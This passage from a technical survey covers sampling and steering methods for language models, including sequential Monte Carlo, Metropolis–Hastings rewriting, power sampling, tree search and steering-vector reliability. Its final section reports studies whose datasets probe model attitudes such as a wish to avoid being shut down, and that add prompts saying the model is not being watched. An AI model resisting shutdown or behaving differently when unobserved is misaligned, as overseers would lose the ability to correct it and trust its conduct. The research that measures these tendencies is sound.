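Computing it exactly would mean going through every possible continuation. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network ψ to approximate it, using a method they call contrastive twist learning. Training raises ψ on the beginnings of texts drawn from the target distribution σ and lowers it on beginnings drawn from the distribution the current ψ produces. As ψ improves, the two sets of texts become alike and the changes cancel out. When exact samples from σ are too rare to collect, the method generates texts with the current ψ and weights them by the true score φ.

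They tested it on the toxic stories with TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Sampling from the unmodified model and weighting only the finished texts generally found no story above the threshold. Resampling along the way with a learned twist eventually found some. Building the twist into the proposal found them with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference. So most of the benefit in this test came from the twist rather than from keeping a population of texts.

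They also compared the learned proposals with two ways of fine-tuning the model toward the same target. The table shows the KL divergence from the target distribution to each method's output, where lower is better. The values are probably in natural-log units (1.44 bits each).

| Task | Contrastive twists | Distributional policy gradient | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic stories | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
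| One-star reviews | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Filling in text before a given ending | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

Twists did best on the first two tasks but did clearly worse than distributional policy gradient on the third, where exact samples from the target were available for training.

Learning is harder when successes are rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, kept the same story model but raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power, so that σ contains almost only very toxic stories. Simple rejection then accepts 0.06% of the model's stories, or one in about 1,700. Their remedy is to move the model itself closer to the target. They sample stories with the current twist, fine-tune the model on them, learn a new twist for the fine-tuned model, and repeat. To keep the original target, they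 replace the score φ with

φ_m(x) = p₀(x) φ(x) / p_m(x)

where p₀ is the original model and p_m the model after m rounds. The KL divergence from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second, so by that measure nearly all the improvement came at once. The procedure also gives up one attraction of steering, which is that the model's weights stay as they are.

A twist function can look accurate and still be useless for resampling. In *LatticeSMC* (2026), a learned twist explained 90% of the variation in future reward across prompts. But resampling compares only particles that continue the same prompt. Among those particles, the twist's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with a much more accurate estimate after the first chunk of text, and 0.35 after the second. Apparently the network had mostly learned which prompts lead to high rewards. Resampling with this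 twist gave a slightly lower reward than leaving the twist out. Anyone who trains a twist should therefore test it on particles from the same prompt.

Some methods avoid training. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers small models toward chosen grammatical constructions. It allows hand-written scores for partial sentences, such as a bonus for words that usually signal the construction. Poorly chosen scores make the weights more uneven but don't change the target distribution.

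Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, estimate ψ* by having the model continue a partial text several times and averaging the results. This requires generating a lot of text, so they do it only for low-scoring duplicates, when deciding whether to accept a rewrite of the last part of the text. With resampling and rewriting combined, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 78.4% on MATH500.

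### How many particles it takes

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on the error of sequential Monte Carlo when the scorer is imperfect. Let the error be the largest difference between the probabilities that the method and the correct distribution give to any set of texts. With N particles and H steps, it is at most

√(C/N) × (H + Σ √D_h)

D_h measures how far the scorer distorts the distribution of partial texts at step h, and is 0 for a perfect scorer. C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the chance of success. In the example with A and B, the chance rises by the largest factor when the target follows A, from 0.10 to 1, so C is 10.

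The bound is very conservative. With a perfect scorer, 100 steps and C = 2, it requires two million particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Practical systems use 10 to 100 and often do well, so the bound is more useful for showing what matters (the length of the text, sudden jumps in the chance of success, and the scorer's errors) than for choosing N. If the model itself proposes the tokens, N must grow at least in proportion to √H in the worst case, even with a perfect scorer. A variant that rejects some of the proposed extensions avoids this requirement.

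With a single particle, the scorer has to be very accurate, because small errors add up over the text and there are no other particles to switch to. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses guidance that reweights one token at a time and never resamples. The paper's error bound for this method is informative only if the scorer's error per step is below 1/(2T), where T is the number of steps. For a text of 200 tokens, that limit is 0.0025.

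Golowich and colleagues also tested their theory on language models. On a task where they knew the correct distribution, both C and the scorer's error predicted how far the samples were from it. On most of the MATH500 mathematics problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat picking the best of 32 complete answers, but less accurate scorers often went with more correct answers. Sampling faithfully from σ and getting the right answer seem to be partly separate, and nobody has yet explained why.

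### Constraints that a program can check

Lew and colleagues introduced sequential Monte Carlo as a general way to steer language models, along with a library in which users write the condition as a short program. Under the five-letter limit, their method continued "The Fed says" with "it will buy $100B in debt per month". They also looked for texts that are probable under both of two different prompts, and found that drawing tokens using both prompts worked better than drawing with one and weighting by the other. Their short workshop paper gives demonstrations but no success rates on a benchmark.

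In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four tasks: writing a goal for a planning program, designing drug-like molecules, writing Python for data analysis, and writing database queries in SQL. They divide constraints by how much computation each takes to check. A grammar is quick to check for every possible next token, so it goes into the proposal. Slower checks, such as running the unfinished program, go into the weights. The tests used ten particles and Llama models with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for Python. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on an index of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.

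| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 6.3% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Grammar forced token by token | 8.6% | 0.19 | not used | 55.9% |
| Grammar, with all weights applied at the end | 25.7% | 0.40 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| Full sequential Monte Carlo | 41.9% | 0.58 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

The slower checks accounted for much of the improvement, and resampling added a good deal more on every task except SQL. Correcting the distortion from forcing the grammar helped less. It raised SQL accuracy by about four points and made little difference elsewhere, so the problem with A and B may be mild in tasks like these. In three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as end-of-text weighting with ten times as many particles. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

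Some of the checks, however, used information that a user may not have. The planning check simulated a plan known to be correct, and the Python check ran the code on the test case supplied with the problem. Users without this information should expect smaller gains. Even with the test case, a Python program's final weight was a weak sign of its correctness, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with about 0.8 for the other three tasks. This makes sense because the check only detected crashes, and many wrong programs run without crashing.

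### One model writes the sampler for another

Writing a good proposal and a good set of checks takes expertise. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write both. A large model, the planner, reads the task and writes a short program that specifies how to extend a text, score each extension and check the final result. A small model, the follower, then generates the text under that program. If the program crashes, the planner gets the error message and tries again.

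The planner was GPT-4o and the follower was Llama-3.2-1B, both from 2024. Many of the tasks came from COLLIE, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a sentence of an exact length or with given words in given positions. Others came from a set of puzzles that included writing poems with a fixed structure and shopping lists within a budget. The table shows the share of valid answers and, after the slash, a judge's rating of coherence out of 10. The sampling methods used 32 particles or samples.

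| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follower alone | 4% / 9.0 | 60% / 7.8 | 8% / 8.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% / 9.1 | 87% / 9.3 | 25% / 9.4 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% / 7.7 | 99% / 8.8 | 82% / 9.0 |
| Planner's program, complete texts checked at the end | 11% / 8.6 | 79% / 8.2 | 25% / 9.0 |
| Planner's program, weighted without resampling | 87% / 5.3 | 80% / 6.3 | 38% / 5.7 |
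| Planner's program, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% / 5.7 | 88% / 7.5 | 42% / 6.4 |

On sentence tasks, the share of valid outputs from a one-billion-parameter model rose from 4% to over 80%, far above that of the much larger model that wrote its program. Coherence fell from 9.0 to below 6, and resampling recovered a little of it by removing texts in which a forced word fitted badly. For example, if the program forces "Glasgow" after "The year begins", the follower assigns that word a very low probability, so the particle's weight drops sharply and resampling replaces the particle.

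The same mechanism can remove the wanted text. On a task that required certain words anywhere in the sentence, the success rate fell when the program used more than eight particles. The program resampled after every word, and a particle that had just used a required word had a lower weight than one that had not yet used it. With more particles, those that delayed the required words were more likely to replace those that had used them. Comparing the particles only after each has reached a required word would avoid this, but the planner kept writing programs that resampled after every word, even when given an expert's version.

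### When one particle takes over

An overconfident scorer causes a related failure, called particle collapse or particle impoverishment. If one partial text gets a much higher score than the others early on, resampling fills the whole set with copies of it. The copies can still diverge later, but they all share the same opening, including any mistakes in it.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematical reasoning in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They scored unfinished solutions with a network called a process reward model. After 1,000 tokens, its ratings were consistently higher than the actual chance of success, which they estimated by completing each solution many times. They also found that runs with a larger effective sample size solved more problems.

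Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights when the set is about to collapse. If particle i has score r_i, its weight is proportional to e^(r_i/τ), and the temperature τ at step t of T is

τ = (N / ESS) × (1 − t/T)

A low effective sample size raises the temperature, which makes the weights more even. For four particles with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 a tenth of the way through, the formula gives a temperature of 2.7.

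| | Weight of the top particle | Weight of each other particle | Effective sample size | Entropy of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before flattening | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.76 bits |
| After flattening | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 1.79 bits |

The top particle is still the most likely to be copied, but the others now have a reasonable chance of surviving. Giannone and colleagues apply the formula only in the first half of a solution and only when the effective sample size is at most half of N. Under those conditions τ can't fall below 1, so the method never sharpens the weights.

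The entropy in the method's name is that of the particle weights, not of the next-token distribution. With four particles, it is highest when their weights are equal, even if each particle's next token is nearly certain, and zero when one particle has all the weight, even if that particle's next token is highly uncertain. In practice, the method responds to the effective sample size and uses entropy only as a second measure of diversity.

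Look-ahead modulation, which is optional, generates one more step for each particle, scores it, multiplies the particle's weight by that score and discards the step. It is a crude twist function that looks one step ahead. Giannone and colleagues report in slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that it runs in only 10 to 12% of steps.

The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, averaged over five runs and over particle counts from 2 to 32.

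| Model and year | Ordinary particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

The version with look-ahead solves more problems in every row, by about 0.5 to 1.5 out of 30. The paper's headline improvement of up to 50% is the largest relative gain at any single budget. On a sample of 128 problems from the easier MATH500, flattening raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 60.2% to 66.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B only from 70.3% to 71.1%, a gain of one problem.

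The effective sample size does not detect duplicate texts. Right after resampling, all the weights are equal, so it equals N even if every particle is a copy of the same text. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) observes that existing particle methods for language models all reset the weights to be equal. It instead limits how uneven the weights may become, which disturbs the set of texts less.

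Flattening the weights helps when the scorer exaggerates real differences, but not when it ranks the particles wrongly. Suppose the scorer in the earlier example had its values reversed, with 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Starting from three As and one B, the B would survive resampling only 14% of the time. If it did survive, the final weighting would correct the scorer's error, because a program can check whether the target token is present. The B particle would then get 81 times the weight of each A. The mathematics experiments had no such correction, because the reward model that guided the search also chose the final answer.

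## Rewriting and branching: Metropolis–Hastings and tree search

Once every particle that starts with B has disappeared, sequential Monte Carlo can't bring B back. Metropolis–Hastings can recover B because it works on a complete text and can rewrite any part of it. Tree search can also recover B because it stores the partial texts it has tried and can return to them.

### Cutting a text and rewriting the end

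One step of Metropolis–Hastings on text works as follows:

1. Choose a position in the current text x at which to cut it.
2. Keep the beginning and have the model write a new ending, which gives a new text x′.
3. Replace x with x′ with a calculated probability, and otherwise keep x.

If σ is the target distribution and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the acceptance probability is

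min(1, σ(x′) q(x | x′) / [σ(x) q(x′ | x)])

The constant Z in σ cancels, so nobody has to compute it.

Suppose the target is p(x)e^(βs(x)) / Z, where s is a score for the concept, such as a judge's rating, and β sets how much the score counts. Call the shared beginning b, the old ending e and the new ending e′. The model writes e′ with probability p(e′ | b), and p(x) equals p(b) p(e | b). If the cut position is equally likely in both texts, the ratio becomes

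[p(b) p(e′ | b) e^(βs′) × p(e | b)] / [p(b) p(e | b) e^(βs) × p(e′ | b)] = e^(β(s′ − s))

The model's probabilities all cancel, so the program accepts x′ with probability min(1, e^(β(s′ − s))). It always accepts a rewrite that raises the score. At β = 1, it accepts a drop of one point 37% of the time and a drop of two points 14% of the time. Because it accepts some worse texts, it can move on from a text that no single rewrite would improve, whereas hill climbing would stop there.

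If the old and new texts differ in length, a given cut position is more likely to be chosen in the shorter one. With uniform choice, each position has probability 1/100 in a text of 100 tokens and 1/200 in a text of 200. The acceptance ratio must therefore include the factor old length divided by new length. Without it, long texts would appear too often.

In the earlier example with A and B, rewriting can correct the proportions. The program forced the target in the starting texts, so only 20% begin with B. Rewrites are accepted only if they contain the target. Half the cuts come before the first token. After such a cut, the model writes a text that begins with B and contains the target with probability 0.18, and one that begins with A and contains the target with probability 0.08. At each step, a text that begins with A has a 9% chance of switching to B, and one that begins with B has a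 4% chance of switching to A. The switches balance when 69% of the texts begin with B, which is the correct share. Without any scorer for partial texts, the share reaches 57% after ten steps and 66% after 20.

The method's main weakness is that it finds rare endings slowly. If only one new ending in 1,000 is about weddings, the program will need about 1,000 attempts to find one, and a score that stays at zero until then gives no guidance. An activation edit could make good endings more common, but the acceptance ratio would then have to include both the edited and the original model's probabilities, because they would no longer cancel.

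Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, used this procedure with a reward model as the score. It needs only the model's text and the reward, so it would also work through an interface that hides probabilities. They set the strength so that the program accepted about half of the rewrites, produced 1,024 texts per question and took a majority vote. (For open-ended tasks, they chose the text with the most word overlap with the others.) These are the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, before its preference training:

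| Method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest reward of 1,024 | 31.6% | 45.3% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | 49.4% | 43.7% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 53.0% | 46.1% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| Metropolis–Hastings, then a vote | 58.0% | 51.5% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Preference-trained model, majority vote | 55.8% | 45.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

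Picking the text with the highest reward out of 1,024 did worst, probably because errors in the reward model often inflate the top score. Extra Metropolis–Hastings steps bring the sample closer to a fixed target distribution instead of pushing the reward ever higher, though that target can still be wrong wherever the reward is wrong. The preference-trained model scored slightly higher on three of the five tests, so the higher average for Metropolis–Hastings comes from the other two, MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

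The acceptance rate can be high even when the text is barely changing. *QUEST* (2024), which introduced this way of proposing rewrites for machine translation, notes that the model's entropy is low when the cut comes near the end of a sentence. The model then often writes the same ending again, and the program accepts it because the score hasn't changed.

### Power sampling

Metropolis–Hastings can also work without an outside score. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the target p(x)^α, where α is an exponent above 1, not a steering strength. If one solution is twice as probable as another under p, it is 16 times as probable under the target when α = 4.

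Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, which is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose the first token is X or Y. X has one possible continuation, which gives a text with probability 0.40, and Y has three, which give texts with probability 0.20 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature favours Y as the first token, while sharpening the probabilities of whole texts favours X.

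| Method | Calculation for X | Share of texts that begin with X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 40% |
| Temperature of 1/2 | 0.40² / (0.40² + 0.60²) | 31% |
| Power sampling | 0.40² / (0.40² + 3 × 0.20²) | 57% |

Power sampling favours X because X leads to the single most probable text. In reasoning, this helps the model avoid a step that looks likely but leads only to improbable solutions.

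Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they make ten attempts to rewrite the text from a random position onward. The new endings come from the model at a temperature of 1/α, so the acceptance ratio is

[p(x′) / p(x)]^α × q(e | b) / q(e′ | b)

where q is the low-temperature probability. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with α = 4. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last row is the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

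| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer to get the rest.

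Power sampling makes a story about weddings more likely only if the model already assigns such stories higher probability than the alternatives, because its target includes no named concept. Changing the target to p(x)^α e^(βs(x)) would add one, but would again require a score s(x).

### Rewriting where entropy is high

Uniform cuts waste many rewrites on tokens that the model would almost certainly write again. Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, the method in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrates the rewrites on uncertain stretches. For each block of 192 tokens, the algorithm does the following:

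1. Write the block at low temperature and record the entropy at each token.
2. If the highest entropy in the block is at or below a threshold θ, leave the block alone and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, find all tokens with entropy above θ, either in the current block or in the whole text so far. Include the eight tokens before each of them as possible cut positions.
4. Choose a cut position at random, with a probability proportional to the highest entropy in the stretch from that position to eight tokens later.
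5. Write five new versions from the cut to the end of the block.
6. Give each version j a weight w_j, equal to the acceptance ratio for power sampling, and draw one version in proportion to the weights.
7. Accept it with probability min(1, W / (W − w_j + 1)), where W is the sum of the five weights. Otherwise keep the old text.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until there have been ten attempts, then go on to the next block.

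For example, if the weights are 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, W is 3. The program draws the first version two thirds of the time and always accepts it, since 3 / (3 − 2 + 1) is above 1. When the program draws the second version, it accepts that version 86% of the time.

The table shows accuracy and speed relative to uniform cuts, averaged over eight runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the paper uses natural logarithms, the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 are 0.58 and 1.15 bits.

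| Where it may cut | θ | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere, uniformly | none | 72.1% / 1× | 55.1% / 1× | 33.9% / 1× |
| High entropy, whole text | 0.4 | 74.4% / 1.2× | 57.3% / 5.4× | 35.7% / 1.3× |
| High entropy, current block | 0.4 | 73.0% / 3.8× | 55.5% / 9.8× | 34.3% / 5.2× |
| High entropy, current block | 0.8 | 69.8% / 8.5× | 56.8% / 12.6× | 36.3% / 6.1× |

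At θ = 0.4, only the MATH500 gains are statistically significant. The paper's main reported accuracy on MATH500, 75.8%, comes from the best single run across four thresholds, and runs at that threshold averaged 74.4%. At θ = 0.8, the method skipped about three quarters of the MATH500 blocks, including some that needed rewriting.

These speed-ups are in running time, not computation. With θ = 0.4 and cuts in the current block, the method generated about 25 tokens for each token of the final answer, well above Karan and Du's estimate for uniform cuts. It finishes sooner because it writes the five versions in parallel and the rewrites are short. Both the way it chooses cuts and the use of five versions seem to improve accuracy on MATH500. Choosing cuts at random within the block lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.9%, and writing one version instead of five lowered it to 71.3%.

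The entropy rules make the sampler approximate because the chance of choosing a given cut differs between the old and new texts, and the acceptance rule leaves out the factor that would correct for this. Skipping blocks also moves the sampler away from its target distribution. The version that cuts only in the current block can't revise an earlier block based on what came later. With blocks of one token, it would be the same as low-temperature sampling. The researchers found no significant difference between this version and uniform cuts in the average log probability of the texts, but two samplers with the same average can still produce different texts.

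### Keeping the correction

Entropy can guide the cuts without changing the target. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, choose cuts where entropy has just risen. With h_t for the entropy at token t, the chance of cutting at token m is proportional to a power of

Δ_m = max(0, h_m − h_{m−1})

They use the rise because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, and the best place to cut is where the decision begins. They also keep the missing factor in the acceptance ratio. Because Δ_m depends only on the text before the cut, which both versions share, this factor is the sum of the powered rises in the old text divided by the same sum in the new text.

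The benefit should be largest when an early choice determines the rest of the text. If a model starts a proof by induction at token 20 of 600, a uniformly random cut has only a 1 in 30 chance of coming early enough to change the approach. Zhou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that the number of steps their method needs grows with the number of decisions, whereas the number needed with uniform cuts can grow with the number of tokens. In their tests, the method beat best-of-N in most settings when both generated about the same number of tokens.

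*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) deals with early choices by running two chains of rewrites. One has a low exponent, so it moves easily between different approaches, and the other has a high exponent and refines one approach. From time to time the chains propose to swap texts. If the high-exponent chain holds x and the other holds y, the standard acceptance probability is

min(1, [p(y) / p(x)]^(α_high − α_low))

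The high-exponent chain therefore always takes over a more probable text that the other chain has found.

### Entropy across layers

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, add a signal from inside the model. Multiplying the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix gives a rough version of the next-token probabilities at that layer, and these have an entropy too. Meng and colleagues check every fourth layer and record the first one where the entropy is at or below 0.36 bits. Dividing that layer's number by the total number of layers and averaging over all tokens gives the collapse depth D. Models with reinforcement learning tend to settle on a token in later layers than the base models they came from, so the method favours texts with a high D:

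π(x) ∝ p(x)^α e^(βD(x))

With the paper's settings of α = 4 and β = 5, a text whose D is higher by 0.1 gains a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. A text that is 13% more probable gains about the same factor from the first term. The depth term therefore matters only between texts of nearly equal probability.

D alone is a weak sign of correctness. Given one right and one wrong solution, the right one has the higher D only about 60% of the time. Meng and colleagues still report better results than plain power sampling in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gain of about four points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7% on MATH500 and from 38.9% to 42.6% on GPQA, and the extra measurements added 8.8% to the running time.

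Switching on the depth term may not account for all of these gains, although the paper presents them as its effect. The paper's figures for plain power sampling with the two Qwen models are identical to Karan and Du's on all three shared benchmarks, which is unlikely for a fresh run of a random method. If Meng and colleagues copied those figures, other differences in setup could explain part of the improvement. They also don't report how much their results vary between runs.

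### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search treats writing as a series of branching choices. The root of the tree is the prompt, each node is a partial text, and its children are different ways to continue it. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four operations:

- **Selection.** Start at the root and keep moving to the most promising child until reaching a node without children.
- **Expansion.** Have the model write several continuations of that partial text.
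- **Scoring.** Estimate how good each new partial text is.
- **Back-up.** Pass the scores back toward the root, so that the next selection can use them.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use this to let small models guide a large one. The large model writes the continuations. Two versions of a small model score them, one with preference training and one without:

V = log p_trained(text) − log p_untrained(text)

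V is high if the preference training made the text more probable. The two small models could in principle represent any concept for which someone has trained one. At the end, the program uses them again to choose among the complete texts.

To select a child, the program combines its value R with a bonus for exploration:

R + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N) × (1 + wH)

Here P is the large model's probability for the continuation (averaged per token), N and N_parent are the numbers of visits to the child and its parent, and H is output entropy. The constants c and w set the size of the bonus. Suppose both constants are 1 and the program has visited the parent nine times.

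| Child | R | P | Visits | H | Total without entropy | Total with entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 bits | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.0 bits | 0.93 | 1.38 |

Entropy changes the choice here. The second child has a lower value, but the model's probability is spread more evenly over the possible continuations from it, so there may be more to find there.

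During back-up, each parent takes the highest value among its children, because the search needs only one good text. With Llama-3-8B, replacing the highest value with the average lowered the score for positive film reviews from 4.80 to 3.29, and for summaries from 2.18 to 1.46. Removing the entropy term lowered the scores only to 4.57 and 2.12, so it seems to matter much less than the back-up rule. All these scores come from larger reward models, and the paper reports no human ratings.

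The full method raised Llama-3-8B's summary score from 1.89 to 2.19. On general instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the guide, it had the best score for six of eight large models under each of two reward models. However, some of the large models had low scores without the search. Under one reward model, the search raised Llama-3-8B from −0.68 to −0.10, but the small guide alone scored 0.64 with less computation. The search was more useful with Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 0.90 to 1.33.

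### Branching in proportion to entropy

Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, use entropy to decide how many continuations to try at each token:

branches = max(1, ⌊B_max × H / log₂ V⌋)

B_max is the largest number allowed, V is the size of the vocabulary, and the brackets mean rounding down. With B_max = 5 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the program tries two continuations only when entropy reaches about 6.8 bits, which is rare. If it computes entropy over a shortlist of 50 tokens, it needs only 2.3 bits to try two. It keeps at most B_max partial texts and drops those that can no longer beat the best one, so a single branch can add computation for many later tokens.

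The table compares this with beam search, which always keeps three partial texts. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SciBench is a set of science problems, and the number after each slash is the number of continuations tried.

| Test | Most likely token only | Beam search | Entropy-based branching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 81.5% / 1,200 | 80.5% / 598 |
| MATH500 | 27.4% | 29.2% / 1,200 | 32.8% / 840 |
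| HumanEval | 27.0% | 28.8% / 1,200 | 31.3% / 965 |
| SciBench | 4.9% | 6.9% / 1,200 | 7.4% / 1,018 |

The differences in accuracy compared with beam search are within the margins of error, so the clearer benefit is using fewer continuations. Evans and colleagues note that an uneven number of branches is harder to run efficiently on a graphics processor.

They also prove that branching more at higher entropy finds more probable text than using a fixed number of branches with the same total budget. The proof assumes, among other things, that a small change in the next-token probabilities changes the value of a continuation only slightly. To steer toward a concept, the search would need a different score.

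### Guarantees and costs compared with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo and Metropolis–Hastings can both aim at the same distribution over texts, but they approach it in different ways.

| Method | Correct proportions in the limit? | Where the computation goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Yes, with ever more particles | Many texts in parallel |
| Metropolis–Hastings with uniform cuts | Yes, with ever more rewrites | One rewrite after another |
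| Cuts at rises in entropy, with the correction | Yes, with ever more rewrites | One rewrite after another |
| Depth-entropy sampling | Yes, with ever more rewrites | Rewrites and checks of middle layers |
| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling | No | Five versions in parallel for each rewrite |
| W2S-AlignTree | No, it looks for one high-scoring text | Continuations and two small models |
| Entropy-based branching | No, it looks for one probable text | A varying number of partial texts |

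Karan and Du warn that the number of rewrites Metropolis–Hastings needs to reach its target distribution may grow exponentially with the length of the text. They use ten per block. Accuracy stopped improving at about that number, but the sampler may not have reached its target, because accuracy would also level off if the chain were stuck in one line of reasoning.

Experiments don't show a clear winner between particle methods and rewriting. *Sample Where You Struggle* quotes published results for Power-SMC, a particle method that also targets p(x)^α. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 74.2% on MATH500 and 34.9% on GPQA, while Metropolis–Hastings scored 74.8% and 38.9%. With the general Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored higher on MATH500 and HumanEval. Meng and colleagues report that Power-SMC with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.2% on MATH500 and 41.3% on GPQA, which would put it ahead of Metropolis–Hastings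 on both. The reported scores for the same method and model thus differ by up to 6.4 points, more than most of the gaps between the methods.

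## How often steering produces the intended behaviour

Sequential Monte Carlo and Metropolis–Hastings are designed to sample from a specified target distribution. An activation edit has no such target, so we can learn its effects only by testing it. An edit may make a behaviour more likely on average but less likely on many individual inputs. It may work on every input in one test but fail with a different prompt or model. It may also cause unintended changes in other behaviour.

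### Effects on individual inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of steering on individual inputs. They used 40 datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions about beliefs, personality and attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they used contrastive activation addition to build a vector from 40% of the questions, then tested it on another 50%. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both now old.

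For each question they measured m, the logit of the answer letter for the wanted behaviour minus the logit of the other letter, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m against α. For these seven evenly spaced strengths, it is

s = Σ α m(α) / 7

A steerability of 2 means each unit of α multiplies the odds of the wanted answer against the other by e², or about 7.4. A negative steerability means the vector makes the wanted answer less likely.

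Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, it was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. A vector with no systematic effect would produce the same share, because small random effects are negative about half the time. But where the typical effect was weak, the inputs often fell into two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was negative. An average near zero can therefore combine two real effects in opposite directions. Negative steerability doesn't always change the answer, however. For example, a value of −0.1 hardly matters if the intended answer leads by 5 logits.

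Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was B, others when it was A, and most worked better when it was "yes". Suppose a vector has a steerability of 3 when the wanted answer is B and −1 when it is A. Its average over a balanced test is 1, which looks like success, but the vector fails on half of the inputs. Tan and colleagues had already randomised the letters in the training pairs, so balancing the data doesn't remove this bias. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. A new search on the least steerable datasets led to the same layer in almost every case, so a poor choice of layer was not the cause either.

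They also changed the prompts, for example by adding "You believe you are not being watched by humans" as a system message or before the question. Datasets that were steerable with the original prompts mostly remained steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was smaller. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak, but it is a problem for steering, which is often meant to make a model do something it normally wouldn't.

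### Agreement among the training examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. Using 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, he found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

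The measure is the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If every difference has length 1, the average cosine equals the length of the average difference. For 400 pairs, that is 1 if the differences all point the same way, and about 1/√400, or 0.05, if their directions are unrelated. In the second case, the steering vector is what remains after the differences mostly cancel out.

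A second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector, measured, for instance, as the gap between their averages divided by their spread. Both predictors can be measured without generating steered text, so a search can reject a doubtful contrast before trying any strengths. Robertson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their searches.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. He concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. If so, rewording the contrasting prompts won't help much with those behaviours.

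### The same method on other models

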